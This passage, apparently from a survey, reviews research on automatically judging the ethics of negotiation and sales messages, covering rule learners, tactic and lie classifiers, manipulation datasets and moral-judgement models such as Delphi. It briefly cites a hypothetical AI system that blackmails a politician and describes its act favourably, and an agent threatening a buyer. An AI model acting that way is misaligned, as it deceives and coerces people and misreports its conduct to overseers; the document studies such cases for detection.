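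The translator is another limitation. It handles only a few kinds of simple English sentence with a small vocabulary from customer service, so the rule might well miss a reply that calls the product "kind to the planet". A haggling message such as "I could maybe do 250 if you pick it up tonight, but don't tell my husband" would be much harder to translate.

The researchers also write that no objective and measurable criterion exists for evaluating moral machines. They add that a logical proof could show that their system follows its specification. Such a proof would guarantee that the verdicts follow from the rules and facts, but a bad rule or a mistranslated sentence would still produce a wrong verdict. The researchers are probably too pessimistic about the lack of a criterion, since they themselves hold that there are objective facts about whether a customer-service answer is ethical. Once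 a company has chosen its code of ethics and annotators have labelled a few hundred unseen replies, anyone can compute precision and recall against those labels. The result would depend on the code chosen, as it does for every classifier of conduct.

### Care robots and an expert's reference model

The group's later papers moved to health care. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) imagine a care-home robot that is asked by a resident, Carla, to fetch insulin from another resident, Dave. The robot consults a human teacher, who asks whether it knows if Dave is diabetic. From six labelled observations, XHAIL learns that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. For two people, the data include both labels, because the robot knew at one time but not at another that the person was not diabetic.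 Treating the act as unethical by default is easier to defend here than in the slogan case, since a wrong guess could kill someone. But the teacher supplied the crucial idea that diabetes matters, and the researchers still list the scarcity of examples as a challenge.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, address the missing criterion. Their rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a patient's illness can be "severe" to a degree of 0.9. Domain experts write a reference model that lists the relevant factors, the rules and some required results, and the builder compares the program with this model. In their example, a care robot must decide whether to accept a patient's refusal to take her medicine or try again. The comparison showed that the program had left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

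After adding them, Dyoub and Lisi ran two numerical checks, each requiring a result above 0.70. The truth of a conclusion is calculated by multiplying the lowest truth value among its conditions by the certainty of the rule. In the first check, a patient has a severe illness (0.9) and a bad mental condition (0.8). Multiplying the lower value, 0.8, by the rule's certainty of 0.9 gives a high risk a truth value of 0.72, which passes. The second check gave 0.64 and failed. It applies two rules in succession, and the published calculation seems to omit the certainty of the second. Including it would lower the result to 0.51.

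Rules can be judged by how well they agree with an expert's reference model, and a company could write such a model for its sales chat. So far, the evidence consists of two checks on hand-written rules in a medical example. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) concludes from a short review that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions remain unexplored.

### Language models as translators

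Large language models could replace the weak translator. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ishay and co-authors that language models reasoned only shallowly but were highly effective at translating logic puzzles into ASP for a solver. The closest results to applying a code of conduct come from law. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, cites a finding by Jurayj and co-authors that language models reasoned better about statutes when combined with a solver for Prolog, an older logic programming language.

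Other researchers have combined language models with rule learners. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) does this for question answering. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) describes a 2025 design in which a language model extracts the structure of a story, an ILP program called ILASP learns rules from it, and a solver uses the rules to answer questions. Splitting the task this way would also suit customer-service replies, and it could spare the human expert much of the work of preparing facts for the learner. However, these results concern puzzles, statutes and stories, so such a hybrid would need to be tested on sales messages.

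A language model could easily recognise "kind to the planet" as the slogan about the environment. Relevance is harder to judge, because deciding whether a slogan answers the customer's question is most of the ethical judgement in this example. If the model wrongly marked the slogan as relevant, the solver would withdraw the verdict, and the justification would look just as orderly. Errors also accumulate when a rule has several conditions. A model that extracted each of three facts correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 73% of the time. A builder would therefore have to check the extracted facts against the chat as well as the verdicts against the labels.

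## Detecting lies, manipulation and bargaining tactics in messages

The rules for customer-service replies apply only after a parser, a person or a language model has turned each sentence into facts. A text classifier skips that step and learns directly from the words of labelled messages. Negotiation researchers have mostly labelled messages for tactics, lies or manipulation. These categories are easier to define than "unethical", but each groups the moves in the bicycle sale differently from an ethical standard.

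### From words to a verdict

The simplest text classifiers count words. Each word in the vocabulary is a feature, and training gives it a weight. The classifier adds up the weighted counts to score a message, using the same kind of sum as for the message about a rival buyer. This method ignores word order, so "the brakes are fine, not cracked" and "the brakes are cracked, not fine" get the same score.

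Some early systems added speech acts, which describe what an utterance does, such as making or refusing an offer. *Negotiation Outcome Classification Using Language Features* (2013) used language features and speech acts to place each utterance from 20 face-to-face negotiations on a scale from integrative to distributive. A second model used the scale to classify the negotiations as successful or unsuccessful, with 80% accuracy at the midpoint, 75% at the three-quarter mark and 85% at the end. Those figures amount to 16, 15 and 17 correct answers out of 20, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 56% to 94%. Success is also a poor guide to conduct, because negotiators who lie can still reach an agreement.

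Later systems use language models such as BERT, which first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text by guessing hidden words. The builder then continues the training on labelled messages, which is called fine-tuning. To classify "I can't go below $250", the model goes through these steps:

1. It splits the message, and usually a few earlier ones, into words and pieces of words.
2. It converts each piece into a list of numbers (768 in the standard version of BERT).
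3. Its layers adjust each list according to the surrounding words, so "fine" gets different numbers in "the brakes are fine" and "a parking fine".
4. It combines the lists into one.
5. It computes a weighted sum of that list for each label and turns the sum into a probability.

A pretrained language model needs fewer labelled examples than a classifier based on word counts because it has already learned that "can't go below" and "the lowest I'd take" mean much the same. But it still cannot distinguish a bluff from an honest limit stated in the same words.

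### A coach that recommends embellishment

Zhou, He and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, built the coaching program behind the NegoCoach dataset. The researchers labelled the tactics in 200 dialogues from CraigslistBargain and trained a logistic regression classifier, which uses the weighted sum described earlier, for each of five tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Labelled messages | Accuracy |
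|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a price | "How about $9k?" | 290 | 0.88 |
| Describe the product | "The car has leather seats." | 228 | 0.88 |
| Embellish the product | "a luxury car with attractive leather seats" | 200 | 0.70 |
| Address the buyer's concerns | says the car has just been serviced | 192 | 0.95 |
| Rephrase the description | "less than 50k miles" for "45k miles" | 136 | 0.74 |

The classifiers' main features measure how closely a message resembles the seller's listing, using the number of shared words, a similarity score from machine translation, and the distance between the two texts' numerical representations. None measures whether a claim is true, so "The TV works like a champ!", another of the researchers' examples of embellishment, would get the same label if the TV were broken.

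The coach treats embellishment as a useful move. It first turns the chat so far into a sequence of tactics, and a neural network predicts which ones a seller might use next. For each of these, an outcome classifier estimates whether using it would improve the seller's chance of a good price. The coach recommends the ones that would, with examples from past negotiations. The researchers measured a good price by the ratio

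r = (sale price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target)

For a bicycle listed at $300 that sells for $270 to a buyer who hoped to pay $200, r is 0.7. The outcome classifier separated the top 22% of negotiations on this measure from the bottom 22% with 83% accuracy, compared with 60% for a version that used only short word sequences. In live chats, the coach raised sellers' profits by 59%. The ratio does not penalise false claims, so if lying about the brakes helped sellers get higher prices, the coach could recommend the type of tactic that includes the lie.

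If the seller of a bicycle falsely says that the brakes are fine, the message would probably be labeled "address the buyer's concerns". The classifier for that tactic also looks for question words in the buyer's previous messages, so the lie fits the category well if the buyer has asked "how are the brakes?" Zhou and colleagues class both this tactic and embellishment as integrative, or win-win. The most accurate of the five classifiers could therefore label the worst lie in the bicycle sale as a win-win tactic.

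The coach uses word lists to detect other tactics. For example, it counts emotional words to detect negative sentiment, as in "Sadly I simply cannot go under 500 dollars." The label would be the same whether the limit was real or, as in move (b), false. Mentioning one's family counts as building rapport, so a seller with no children could get that label by claiming that her son has outgrown the bicycle.

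These labels could still help to build a classifier of ethical conduct. It could apply one threshold to messages labeled as being about price and another to claims about safety. However, someone would have to add to the labels the facts of each case and a verdict on whether the conduct was ethical.

### Campsite neighbours and Diplomacy players

Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, collected 1,030 dialogues between campsite neighbours. Three of the researchers labelled 396 of the dialogues (4,615 utterances) for nine strategies, such as small talk, claiming a need, and playing down the partner's needs. On a sample of ten dialogues, their agreement ranged from 0.42 for empathy and coordination to 0.89 for claiming a need on behalf of others, where 1 is perfect. The researchers left empathy and coordination out of their experiments because of the low agreement.

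They compared word counts with two ways of using BERT, one with a separate model for each strategy and one with a shared model that learned all seven remaining strategies together. The scores are F1 on a 100-point scale:

| Strategy | Share of utterances | Word counts | Separate BERT models | Best shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 23% | 64.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| Claiming a need of one's own | 21% | 57.2 | 72.3 | 75.2 |
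| Saying one doesn't need an item | 4% | 17.5 | 16.4 | 46.2 |
| Playing down the partner's needs | 3% | 14.3 | 20.4 | 47.3 |
| Average of all seven | | 43.4 | 58.5 | 68.3 |

Fine-tuning BERT separately for each strategy hardly helped with the two rarest ones, while sharing one model across strategies more than doubled their scores. The best version was also trained on the unlabelled dialogues, and its training data included each utterance with a strategy twice. The same approach might help with unethical messages, which are also likely to be rare, though an F1 of 47 is still low for a program whose output will be used to accuse someone.

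CaSiNo has no label for deception, although Chawla and colleagues list deception, misrepresentation and emotional manipulation among the problems that a system trained on human negotiations might pick up. Their sample dialogue illustrates the gap. One participant had water as the lowest priority and wrote beforehand, "We don't drink water that often," but then told the partner that "Water is a little important to us too though" and suggested splitting it or getting more food instead. The annotators labelled this message as coordination, which Chawla and colleagues class as a prosocial strategy.

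The message might be a mild bluff or simply true, because even a low-priority package was worth three points. But the researchers had randomly assigned and recorded everyone's priorities, so someone could compare each claimed need in the 396 dialogues with the speaker's priorities. This would catch a person who claimed to need firewood most when it was their lowest priority, but it could not show whether their children really get cold at night.

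Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023), in *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, labelled tactics in over 10,000 messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and then submit their moves in secret. Five online workers judged each sentence but agreed well enough on only one label, "reasoning". Five annotators with master's degrees in linguistics then relabelled 6,000 sentences for friendliness and for mentions of the speaker's, recipient's or another player's moves.

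The researchers tried fifteen kinds of classifier and got the best results from fine-tuned language models. For friendliness, the best one had an accuracy of 0.760 and a macro F1 of 0.738. For reasoning, the accuracy was 0.712, which is lower than a program would get by always answering "reasoning", since 79% of the sentences contained reasoning. The classifier's F1 on the sentences without reasoning was only 0.204.

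The researchers also restricted the tactic labels to sentences that the sender had marked as truthful, to control for differences between senders. The human labels therefore cannot show whether liars are friendlier or give more reasons than honest players.

### Lies marked by the people who told them

The truth labels came from *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) by Denis Peskov and co-authors. Players marked each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Because senders know what they are planning, their labels can distinguish a lie from a promise of support that a player made sincerely but later decided to break, which annotators of ordinary transcripts cannot do.

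About 5% of the messages were lies. Peskov's best model, which took into account earlier messages and which player was ahead, had a macro F1 of about 57 out of 100. The human recipients scored about 58. Labelling every message truthful would score about 49, so neither the model nor the players were very good at detecting lies. The players knew the game, had dealt with each other for days, and had every reason to watch for betrayal. Their low score suggests that the words and the state of the game often contained too little evidence to identify a lie, although a better model might find clues that people miss.

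Knowing the tactics in a message did not make it much easier to predict whether the recipient would believe it. Jaidka and colleagues ran their tactic classifiers on the whole corpus and combined the results with a language model. Recipients had doubted only 4.3% of the messages. The best combination identified these with an F1 of 0.072, and its accuracy of 0.942 was below the 0.957 achieved by predicting that every message was believed. After controlling for the other tactics, the researchers found that friendly messages and messages about the speaker's own plans were slightly less likely to be believed. They had not expected this, and suggested afterwards that such messages offer the recipient little of use.

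These scores for belief are also weak evidence about lying. Recipients can believe a lie or doubt the truth, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn to detect what sounds suspicious to Diplomacy players. In a sale, it might flag honest sellers who sound awkward and miss lies that are told fluently.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the value of a proposed deal, as well as the wording of the message, to detect deception in Diplomacy. Skilled players notice when an offer sounds too good to be true. The program extracts the proposed deal and estimates its value to the players using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by playing the game and receiving rewards. It then combines those estimates with features of the text. This method detected deception with high precision, while a large language model used for comparison flagged many truthful messages. The result is encouraging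 for negotiation, where prices also provide evidence beyond the wording. For example, a buyer has reason to be suspicious of a nearly new bicycle offered for $60, however well written the message is.

The method has less evidence to use when the terms look normal. If the bicycle usually sells for about $260, a seller who claims a rival offer of $260 is asking for nothing unusual, whether or not that offer exists. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the board and the rules define the value of each position, but a seller knows more about the bicycle than any program that estimates its value from the advertisement.

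Labeling a message as a lie does not establish that it was unethical. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and every player knows this, so the game meets the conditions that defenders of Carr's poker analogy require for deception to be acceptable. A classifier trained on Diplomacy messages could detect lies perfectly without having seen an example of misconduct.

In the bicycle sale, moves (b), (c) and (d) are all lies. A lie label would not distinguish the false limit, which the American Bar Association's comment ordinarily allows, from the false claim about the brakes, which almost nobody would defend. It would not apply to move (e), because the seller says nothing. It would also miss true statements that mislead. If a mechanic checked the brakes in April and the crack appeared in June, a message mentioning only the April check would misinform the buyer as badly as a lie.

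Software agents also can't be asked to mark their lies as a Diplomacy player does. A builder could ask a language model whether it meant to deceive, but the answer would be another generated message that needs checking. Comparing each claim with the agent's instructions is more dependable, and a contradiction is reason enough to stop the message even if the intent is unclear.

### Manipulation in films and reality shows

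Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, define mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses almost the same definition in its instructions to language models. Taken literally, this definition covers most sales talk. A seller who truthfully says that a bicycle rides beautifully is trying to improve the buyer's perception of it for her own benefit. The annotators must have used a narrower definition than the written one, which may be partly why they often disagreed.

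Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Because manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation, they searched a large collection for 175 phrases typical of manipulators and used a BERT classifier to find more candidates. To train the classifier, they checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and judged only 464 to be so. Three students from a pool of 17 then labelled each dialogue in the dataset as manipulative or not, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596. They also labelled the techniques used, from a list of 11 that included intimidation and feigned innocence, and the vulnerabilities targeted, from a list of five that included naivety.

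The main test used dialogues on which all three annotators had agreed. About 69% of these were manipulative, so the last row of the table shows how a program would do if it gave that answer every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions only | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.682 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with three examples | 0.724 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.683 |
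| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.766 | 0.786 | 0.904 | 0.700 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.768 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.731 |
| Always "manipulative" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

RoBERTa is a relative of BERT, and Llama 2 is a larger model from Meta. GPT-4 Turbo, given only instructions, was less accurate than always giving the same answer. Fine-tuned Llama 2 performed best, but judging from its precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 38% of the harmless dialogues. If only 5% of conversations were manipulative, as in the invented bicycle market, and the error rates stayed the same, about one in ten of its flags would be correct. These were also the easier dialogues, and Llama 2's accuracy fell to 0.748 when all 4,000 were included with majority labels.

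Wang and colleagues found that the models tended to mistake profanity and other toxic language for manipulation, which caused many of the false alarms. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B flagged 879 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues, and GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312. A model that makes this mistake would be more likely to flag a blunt but honest seller and to miss a polite manipulator. Emotion did not separate manipulative from non-manipulative dialogues either, since joy and anger were the most common emotions in both.

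The models did even worse at naming the technique. When GPT-4 Turbo reported that someone was playing the victim, it was right about one time in 18. That technique resembles a buyer who falsely claims to be short of money. The list also includes "persuasion or seduction". Negotiators are supposed to persuade, so anyone using these categories for a sales agent would have to decide which forms of persuasion to allow.

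Film dialogue is written to be dramatic and easy to follow. The 2025 datasets are closer to everyday talk. MultiManip, the dataset in *SELF-PERCEPT*, consists of 220 conversations from reality shows, which can involve several people. Half of the conversations are manipulative. Reality shows are still edited for entertainment, and participants know they are on camera. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B often failed to detect the manipulation. They did better with a two-stage prompt that had them first describe how the speakers behaved and then use those observations to judge whether the conversation was manipulative.

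ReaMent, the dataset that accompanies *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation*, has 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews, group discussions and everyday activities. The dialogues contain the hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences that film scripts leave out. A smaller dataset, LegalCon, has 1,038 courtroom exchanges, which are closer to negotiation because the speakers have opposing interests. To make better use of limited data, the ReaMent paper describes training models on additional generated dialogues and on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation).

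GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 are several generations old, and newer models have overtaken GPT-4o too, so all three models' scores are a poor estimate of what current models can do. Better models may well stop confusing swearing with manipulation, since the difference is usually visible in the text. It is less clear how much they can improve on cases that depend on what the speaker knows, such as whether a buyer's claim of hardship is true.

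### Moving a classifier to another setting

Because labelled negotiations are scarce, developers want to train a classifier on one kind of conversation and use it on another. Wegener (2021), in *How to Analyze Communication Data from Laboratory Experiments*, tested this approach with messages from two trust games. In the first, which Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published in 2006, player A decides whether to trust player B. If A does, B can keep $14, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. Before A decides, B can send a message, such as a promise to roll.

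Charness and Dufwenberg had sorted 81 such messages into promises and "empty talk". Wegener used them to train IBM Watson Conversation, a commercial program whose inner workings IBM had not published. He built 3,415 training sets of 8 to 54 messages and tested each classifier on 44 messages from a near-replication by Cary Deck and co-authors. For 1,743 of the training sets (51%), kappa between the program's labels and the human labels was above 0.6, the usual threshold for substantial agreement. On the messages from the original experiment that were not used for training, only 1,259 (37%) reached that level.

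Oddly, the classifiers did better on the new experiment than on the one they were trained on. The new messages may have been easier to classify. The test on the original experiment was also unstable, because a training set of 54 messages left only 27 for testing, and with so few, a handful of mistakes can change kappa a lot. The mix of categories in the training set mattered more than its origin. Of the 1,672 training sets that fell short on the new messages, 1,390 had eight or fewer examples of one of the two categories.

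Wegener stresses that the result depends heavily on how similar the two experiments and their evaluators' instructions were. The players had the same roles and faced nearly the same choice, so their promises used similar words. The classifier also did not need to detect intent, because "I will choose to roll" is a promise whether or not B intends to keep it. Wegener warns that categories with less distinctive wording would be harder to separate, and true and false statements of a seller's limit are an extreme case.

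*MentalManip* includes a harder test of transfer, in which the label changes as well as the setting. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on seven existing datasets about stress, depression, hate speech and other toxic language, then tested it on manipulation in film dialogues. The training did little to help the model detect manipulation, and its accuracy ranged from 0.691 to 0.727, hardly better than always answering "manipulative". RoBERTa did worse after training on several of the datasets, and when trained on hateful comments about Fox News stories, it flagged no dialogues as manipulative.

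A classifier trained on films or board games therefore needs to be tested on labelled negotiations before anyone relies on it. Estimating its recall to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 100 unethical messages. If 5% of messages are unethical, finding that many means labelling a random sample of about 2,000, and the labellers need access to the facts behind each message.

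## General models of moral judgement applied to dialogue

Labelled negotiations are scarce, but researchers have collected more than a million labelled descriptions of everyday conduct and trained models to judge any act described in a sentence or two. A developer could try such a model on a seller's messages without labelling any negotiations. However, these models are built to judge descriptions of what somebody did, not messages such as "the brakes are fine".

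### Models trained on described acts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Online workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. In the commonsense part, a narrator describes an action of their own, and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. The model also gives yes-or-no answers in most of the other parts, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. For well-being, it scores how pleasant each situation is.

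The best model, a fine-tuned relative of BERT called ALBERT, averaged 71.0% over the five parts. Guessing would average 24.2%, which is low because in three of the parts a model gets credit only for classifying a whole group of related examples correctly. ALBERT averaged 47.9% on a harder test, whose examples were filtered to reduce misleading cues that a model could exploit. On the commonsense part, which is the closest to labelling conduct as ethical or unethical, RoBERTa scored 90.4% on the regular test and 63.4% on the harder one. Guessing would give 50% on that part.

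Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality*, combined ETHICS with several other datasets to get 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, and trained a model called Delphi on them. Delphi answers with yes, no or a short phrase. Its answer to "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". Adding "to save a child" changes the answer to "it's OK", and adding "to please a child" instead changes it back. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a much larger general model. Other researchers have since used Delphi to steer game-playing agents. Critics dispute whether anyone should automate moral judgement.

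The group's journal account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), notes that millions of people already rely on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. People who want advice usually describe their own situation, including the awkward parts, whereas a classifier monitoring a negotiation has to work without such an account from the person it monitors.

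### Moral labels for chatbot conversations

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is one of two datasets from that year that label dialogue directly. It contains 38,000 pairs of a question from Reddit and a chatbot's reply. For each pair, three workers from a pool of 186 in the United States each wrote a "rule of thumb", such as "Breaking the law is wrong". They recorded whether the reply agreed with the rule, disagreed with it or did neither. They also rated how serious it is to break the rule, estimated how many people worldwide accept it, and chose the values behind it from a list of six that includes care, fairness and liberty.

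The dataset labels each reply against individual moral rules, with no overall verdict of "ethical" or "unethical". In one example, a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana to relax, and its reply broke two of the applicable rules and agreed with two others. Classifiers scored an F1 of 76.0 out of 100 at predicting whether a reply agreed with a rule, compared with 82.9 for people. Models that wrote the rules themselves did worse, and even the best wrote an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time.

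The agreement classifier takes the rule as an input, so a company could supply one from its own code of conduct, such as that sellers should describe their goods truthfully. Ziems and colleagues point out that some replies are wrong only in context. For instance, one chatbot, when asked about its latest romantic interest, said how much it loved its sister. A model can read that context because it is in the question, whereas the crack in the bicycle seller's brake is not in the dialogue.

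*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu et al., 2022) contains 58,137 dialogues in which GPT-3 plays someone who raises an unethical, rude or dangerous topic, and crowdworkers write replies that encourage better behaviour. Three annotators placed each of GPT-3's turns into one of three categories: casual, needs caution, or needs intervention, meaning a human should step in. Two further labels, "possibly needs caution" and "probably needs caution", record split votes. Agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Of the utterances, 42% needed caution. Canary, a model trained on these labels, generates a label and the rules of thumb that explain it. Other language models gave significantly more prosocial responses when guided by Canary.

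Kim and colleagues created the opening lines of ProsocialDialog's dialogues by having GPT-3 turn descriptions of acts into speech. For example, "Not getting treatment for my sick child" became "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child." As a result, the speaker often admits to the misconduct. In a dishonest sale, the seller's message is the misconduct, and it contains no admission. A classifier trained on ProsocialDialog might well flag a message the bicycle seller could write to a friend, "I told him the brakes were fine, but one is cracked", and pass the one she writes to the buyer, "the brakes are fine".

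### Turning a message into an act

Before a model like Delphi can judge move (d), someone has to turn the message into a description of an act, and several descriptions are possible. The verdicts below are guesses at what most people would answer, which is what Delphi is trained to predict.

| Description given to the model | Likely verdict | What the writer had to know or decide |
|---|---|---|
| telling a buyer the brakes are fine | acceptable | only the message |
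| telling a buyer the brakes are fine when one is cracked | wrong | the state of the brakes |
| passing on the owner's assurance about the brakes | acceptable | where the claim came from |
| reassuring a nervous buyer | acceptable | which facts to leave out |
| lying to a buyer about the brakes | wrong | that the seller knew, and that "lying" is the right word |

The second description contains almost everything needed for a verdict. Its writer had already discovered that the brake was cracked, compared the claim with that fact, and decided that the crack was relevant. The model only has to supply the general principle that people should not make false claims about brakes, and few builders would need a dataset of 1.7 million judgements to identify that principle. If the writer does not know about the crack, the model receives the first description and will probably judge the lie acceptable.

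Wording matters even more for move (b), the seller's claim that she cannot go below $250. The claim could be described as "lying to a buyer about the lowest price one would accept" or as "bargaining firmly over a price". People disagree about whether it is wrong, and each description favours one side. "Telling a buyer that one's lowest price is $250 when it is $180" is more neutral. The model's output would reflect how crowdworkers might judge this version, but not necessarily the customs of bargaining.

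*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) applies Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of premise. Moral reasoning needs a general premise, such as "unhealthy foods should be avoided", and a particular one, such as "this food is unhealthy". High accuracy on a dataset of situations that have already been described is evidence that a model has learned general premises, but not that anyone can reliably supply the particular ones.

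An agent that described its own acts would also have a reason to describe them favourably. In Fitzgerald's example, a system that blackmails a politician reports that it is helping him to "re-orient his policy objectives". A separate program could write the descriptions from the transcript and the seller's records. But if it found that a claim contradicted the records, it would already have detected the lie, so the moral model would add little.

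A general model is more useful when the facts are clear and nobody has written a rule for the tactic. Suppose an agent threatens to tell the buyer's employer about his haggling unless he pays $300. The threat is in the message itself, so describing the act requires no outside information. A model trained on a wide range of conduct could probably classify the threat as wrong even if its training data contained no sales.

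### Small edits that reverse the right answer

A model given an accurate description may still respond to the wrong words in it. Fitzgerald tested this with a contrast set, a group of test examples with small, deliberate changes. The examples came from *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset of about 12,000 short stories. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. A classifier receives one of the two actions and predicts whether it is moral.

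Fitzgerald edited the first 333 rows in several ways and ran them through a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Most of the edits left the correct label unchanged. In the "facts changed" set, Fitzgerald changed as few words as possible, often three to five, to reverse the correct label.

| Edit | Correct label | Rows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | unchanged | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| names or genders swapped | unchanged | 324 | 100% |
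| misleading norm attached | unchanged | 180 | 98.3% |
| wrong moral verdict stated outright | unchanged | 227 | 77.1% |
| wrong moral verdict implied | unchanged | 101 | 59.4% |
| facts changed | reversed | 188 | 51.6% |
| facts changed, object of the act only | reversed | 23 | 26.1% |

The paper's summary gives slightly different figures. Its starting figure is 99.8%, the accuracy the dataset's creators reported for their own model, and its result for misleading norms is 98.8%. Its 77% for suggestive wording covers only outright statements, and the accuracy is 71.7% when implied verdicts are included.

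An accuracy of 51.6% means that the model changed its classification in about half of the cases where it should have. A classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had classified nearly all the original stories correctly and the edits reversed the correct labels. When only the object changed, the model changed its classification in 6 of 23 cases. In one of these stories, a child gives cigarettes to her classmates, and Fitzgerald replaced them with candy cigarettes. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a model that had learned to associate cigarettes and children with wrongdoing would classify both as wrong.

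Adding a statement of the wrong verdict to a story made the model misjudge it nearly a quarter of the time. One edited story begins "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". A classifier with this weakness would be easy to fool in a negotiation, where sellers routinely call their own offers fair and honest. The model seems to have learned some morality and some shortcuts, and the ordinary test could not distinguish them because the shortcuts also produced correct answers there. RoBERTa's drop in performance on the harder version of ETHICS also suggests this.

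The exact percentages are less reliable because the study was a project for an online course, one person wrote the edits and decided the new labels, and 6 correct answers out of 23 are compatible with a true accuracy between 10% and 48%. Some of the implied verdicts arguably also change the facts. Throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children" is worse than throwing away clothes nobody wanted, so the model may have been right to judge it more harshly.

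The starting accuracy is also inflated, because the input included the consequences of each action. These are not yet known when a classifier screens a seller's message before the buyer reads it. According to Fitzgerald, accuracy in the original experiments on the dataset was 84% when the classifier was given only the action, and 99% when it was also given the norm, context and consequences.

This resistance to misleading norms is usually desirable, since a model shouldn't approve of cruelty because the prompt praises it. It is less useful in bargaining, where a builder might supply the norm that negotiators may overstate their limits and the classifier might still label move (b) unethical. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) used Moral Stories to study this problem of social settings whose norms differ from the mainstream, and proposed a way to adapt a model to those norms. Their method removes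 bias from the training data and changes the question from whether an act is moral to whether it follows from a given norm.

### Do current language models still change their verdicts?

Language models have improved greatly since RoBERTa was released in 2019. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simple paraphrasing now rarely changes a model's moral verdict, but changing who tells the story often does.

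*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) has the most encouraging result on paraphrases. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least 9 of 10 scenarios, whether or not they reasoned at length first. But ten scenarios is a very small sample. A model that changed its verdict on 20% of paraphrases would still give consistent verdicts on at least 9 scenarios more than a third of the time.

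van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used a much larger sample, with 129,156 judgements by four somewhat older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Surface edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, while telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Some 37.9% of the dilemmas kept the same verdict under surface edits but not under a change of viewpoint. Most of the instability was in morally ambiguous cases.

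If the buyer's software and the seller's software each described the same negotiation from its own side to the same model, they could get different verdicts even if neither said anything false. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a related problem on a benchmark that presents a conflict from each person's perspective. The model sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases. Training it on its own moral arguments reduced this only to 44.0%. The same training had a larger effect on ambiguous cases where swapping the order of two options changed the verdict, which fell from 14.3% to 6.6%.

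Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training. It reduced the effect of option order to 2.1% and the rate at which the model sided with both narrators to 26.8%. But the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 before. A seller's agent that referred every such case to its principal would waste some of the principal's time, but that is a small drawback if the verdicts really are less biased.

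Specifying an ethical standard in the prompt doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) found that several state-of-the-art models gave inconsistent judgements on scenarios that differed only slightly, even when the prompt specified a single ethical stance.

A model can also be too stable, giving the same judgement after a small edit changes what happened. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this with 30 scenarios, some of which changed by a single letter. Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. In another scenario, a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves became one who always pays them off before buying food for their children. People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then,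 so newer ones may well do better, but this is the same kind of mistake as the one about candy cigarettes, and high consistency under rewording would not reveal it.

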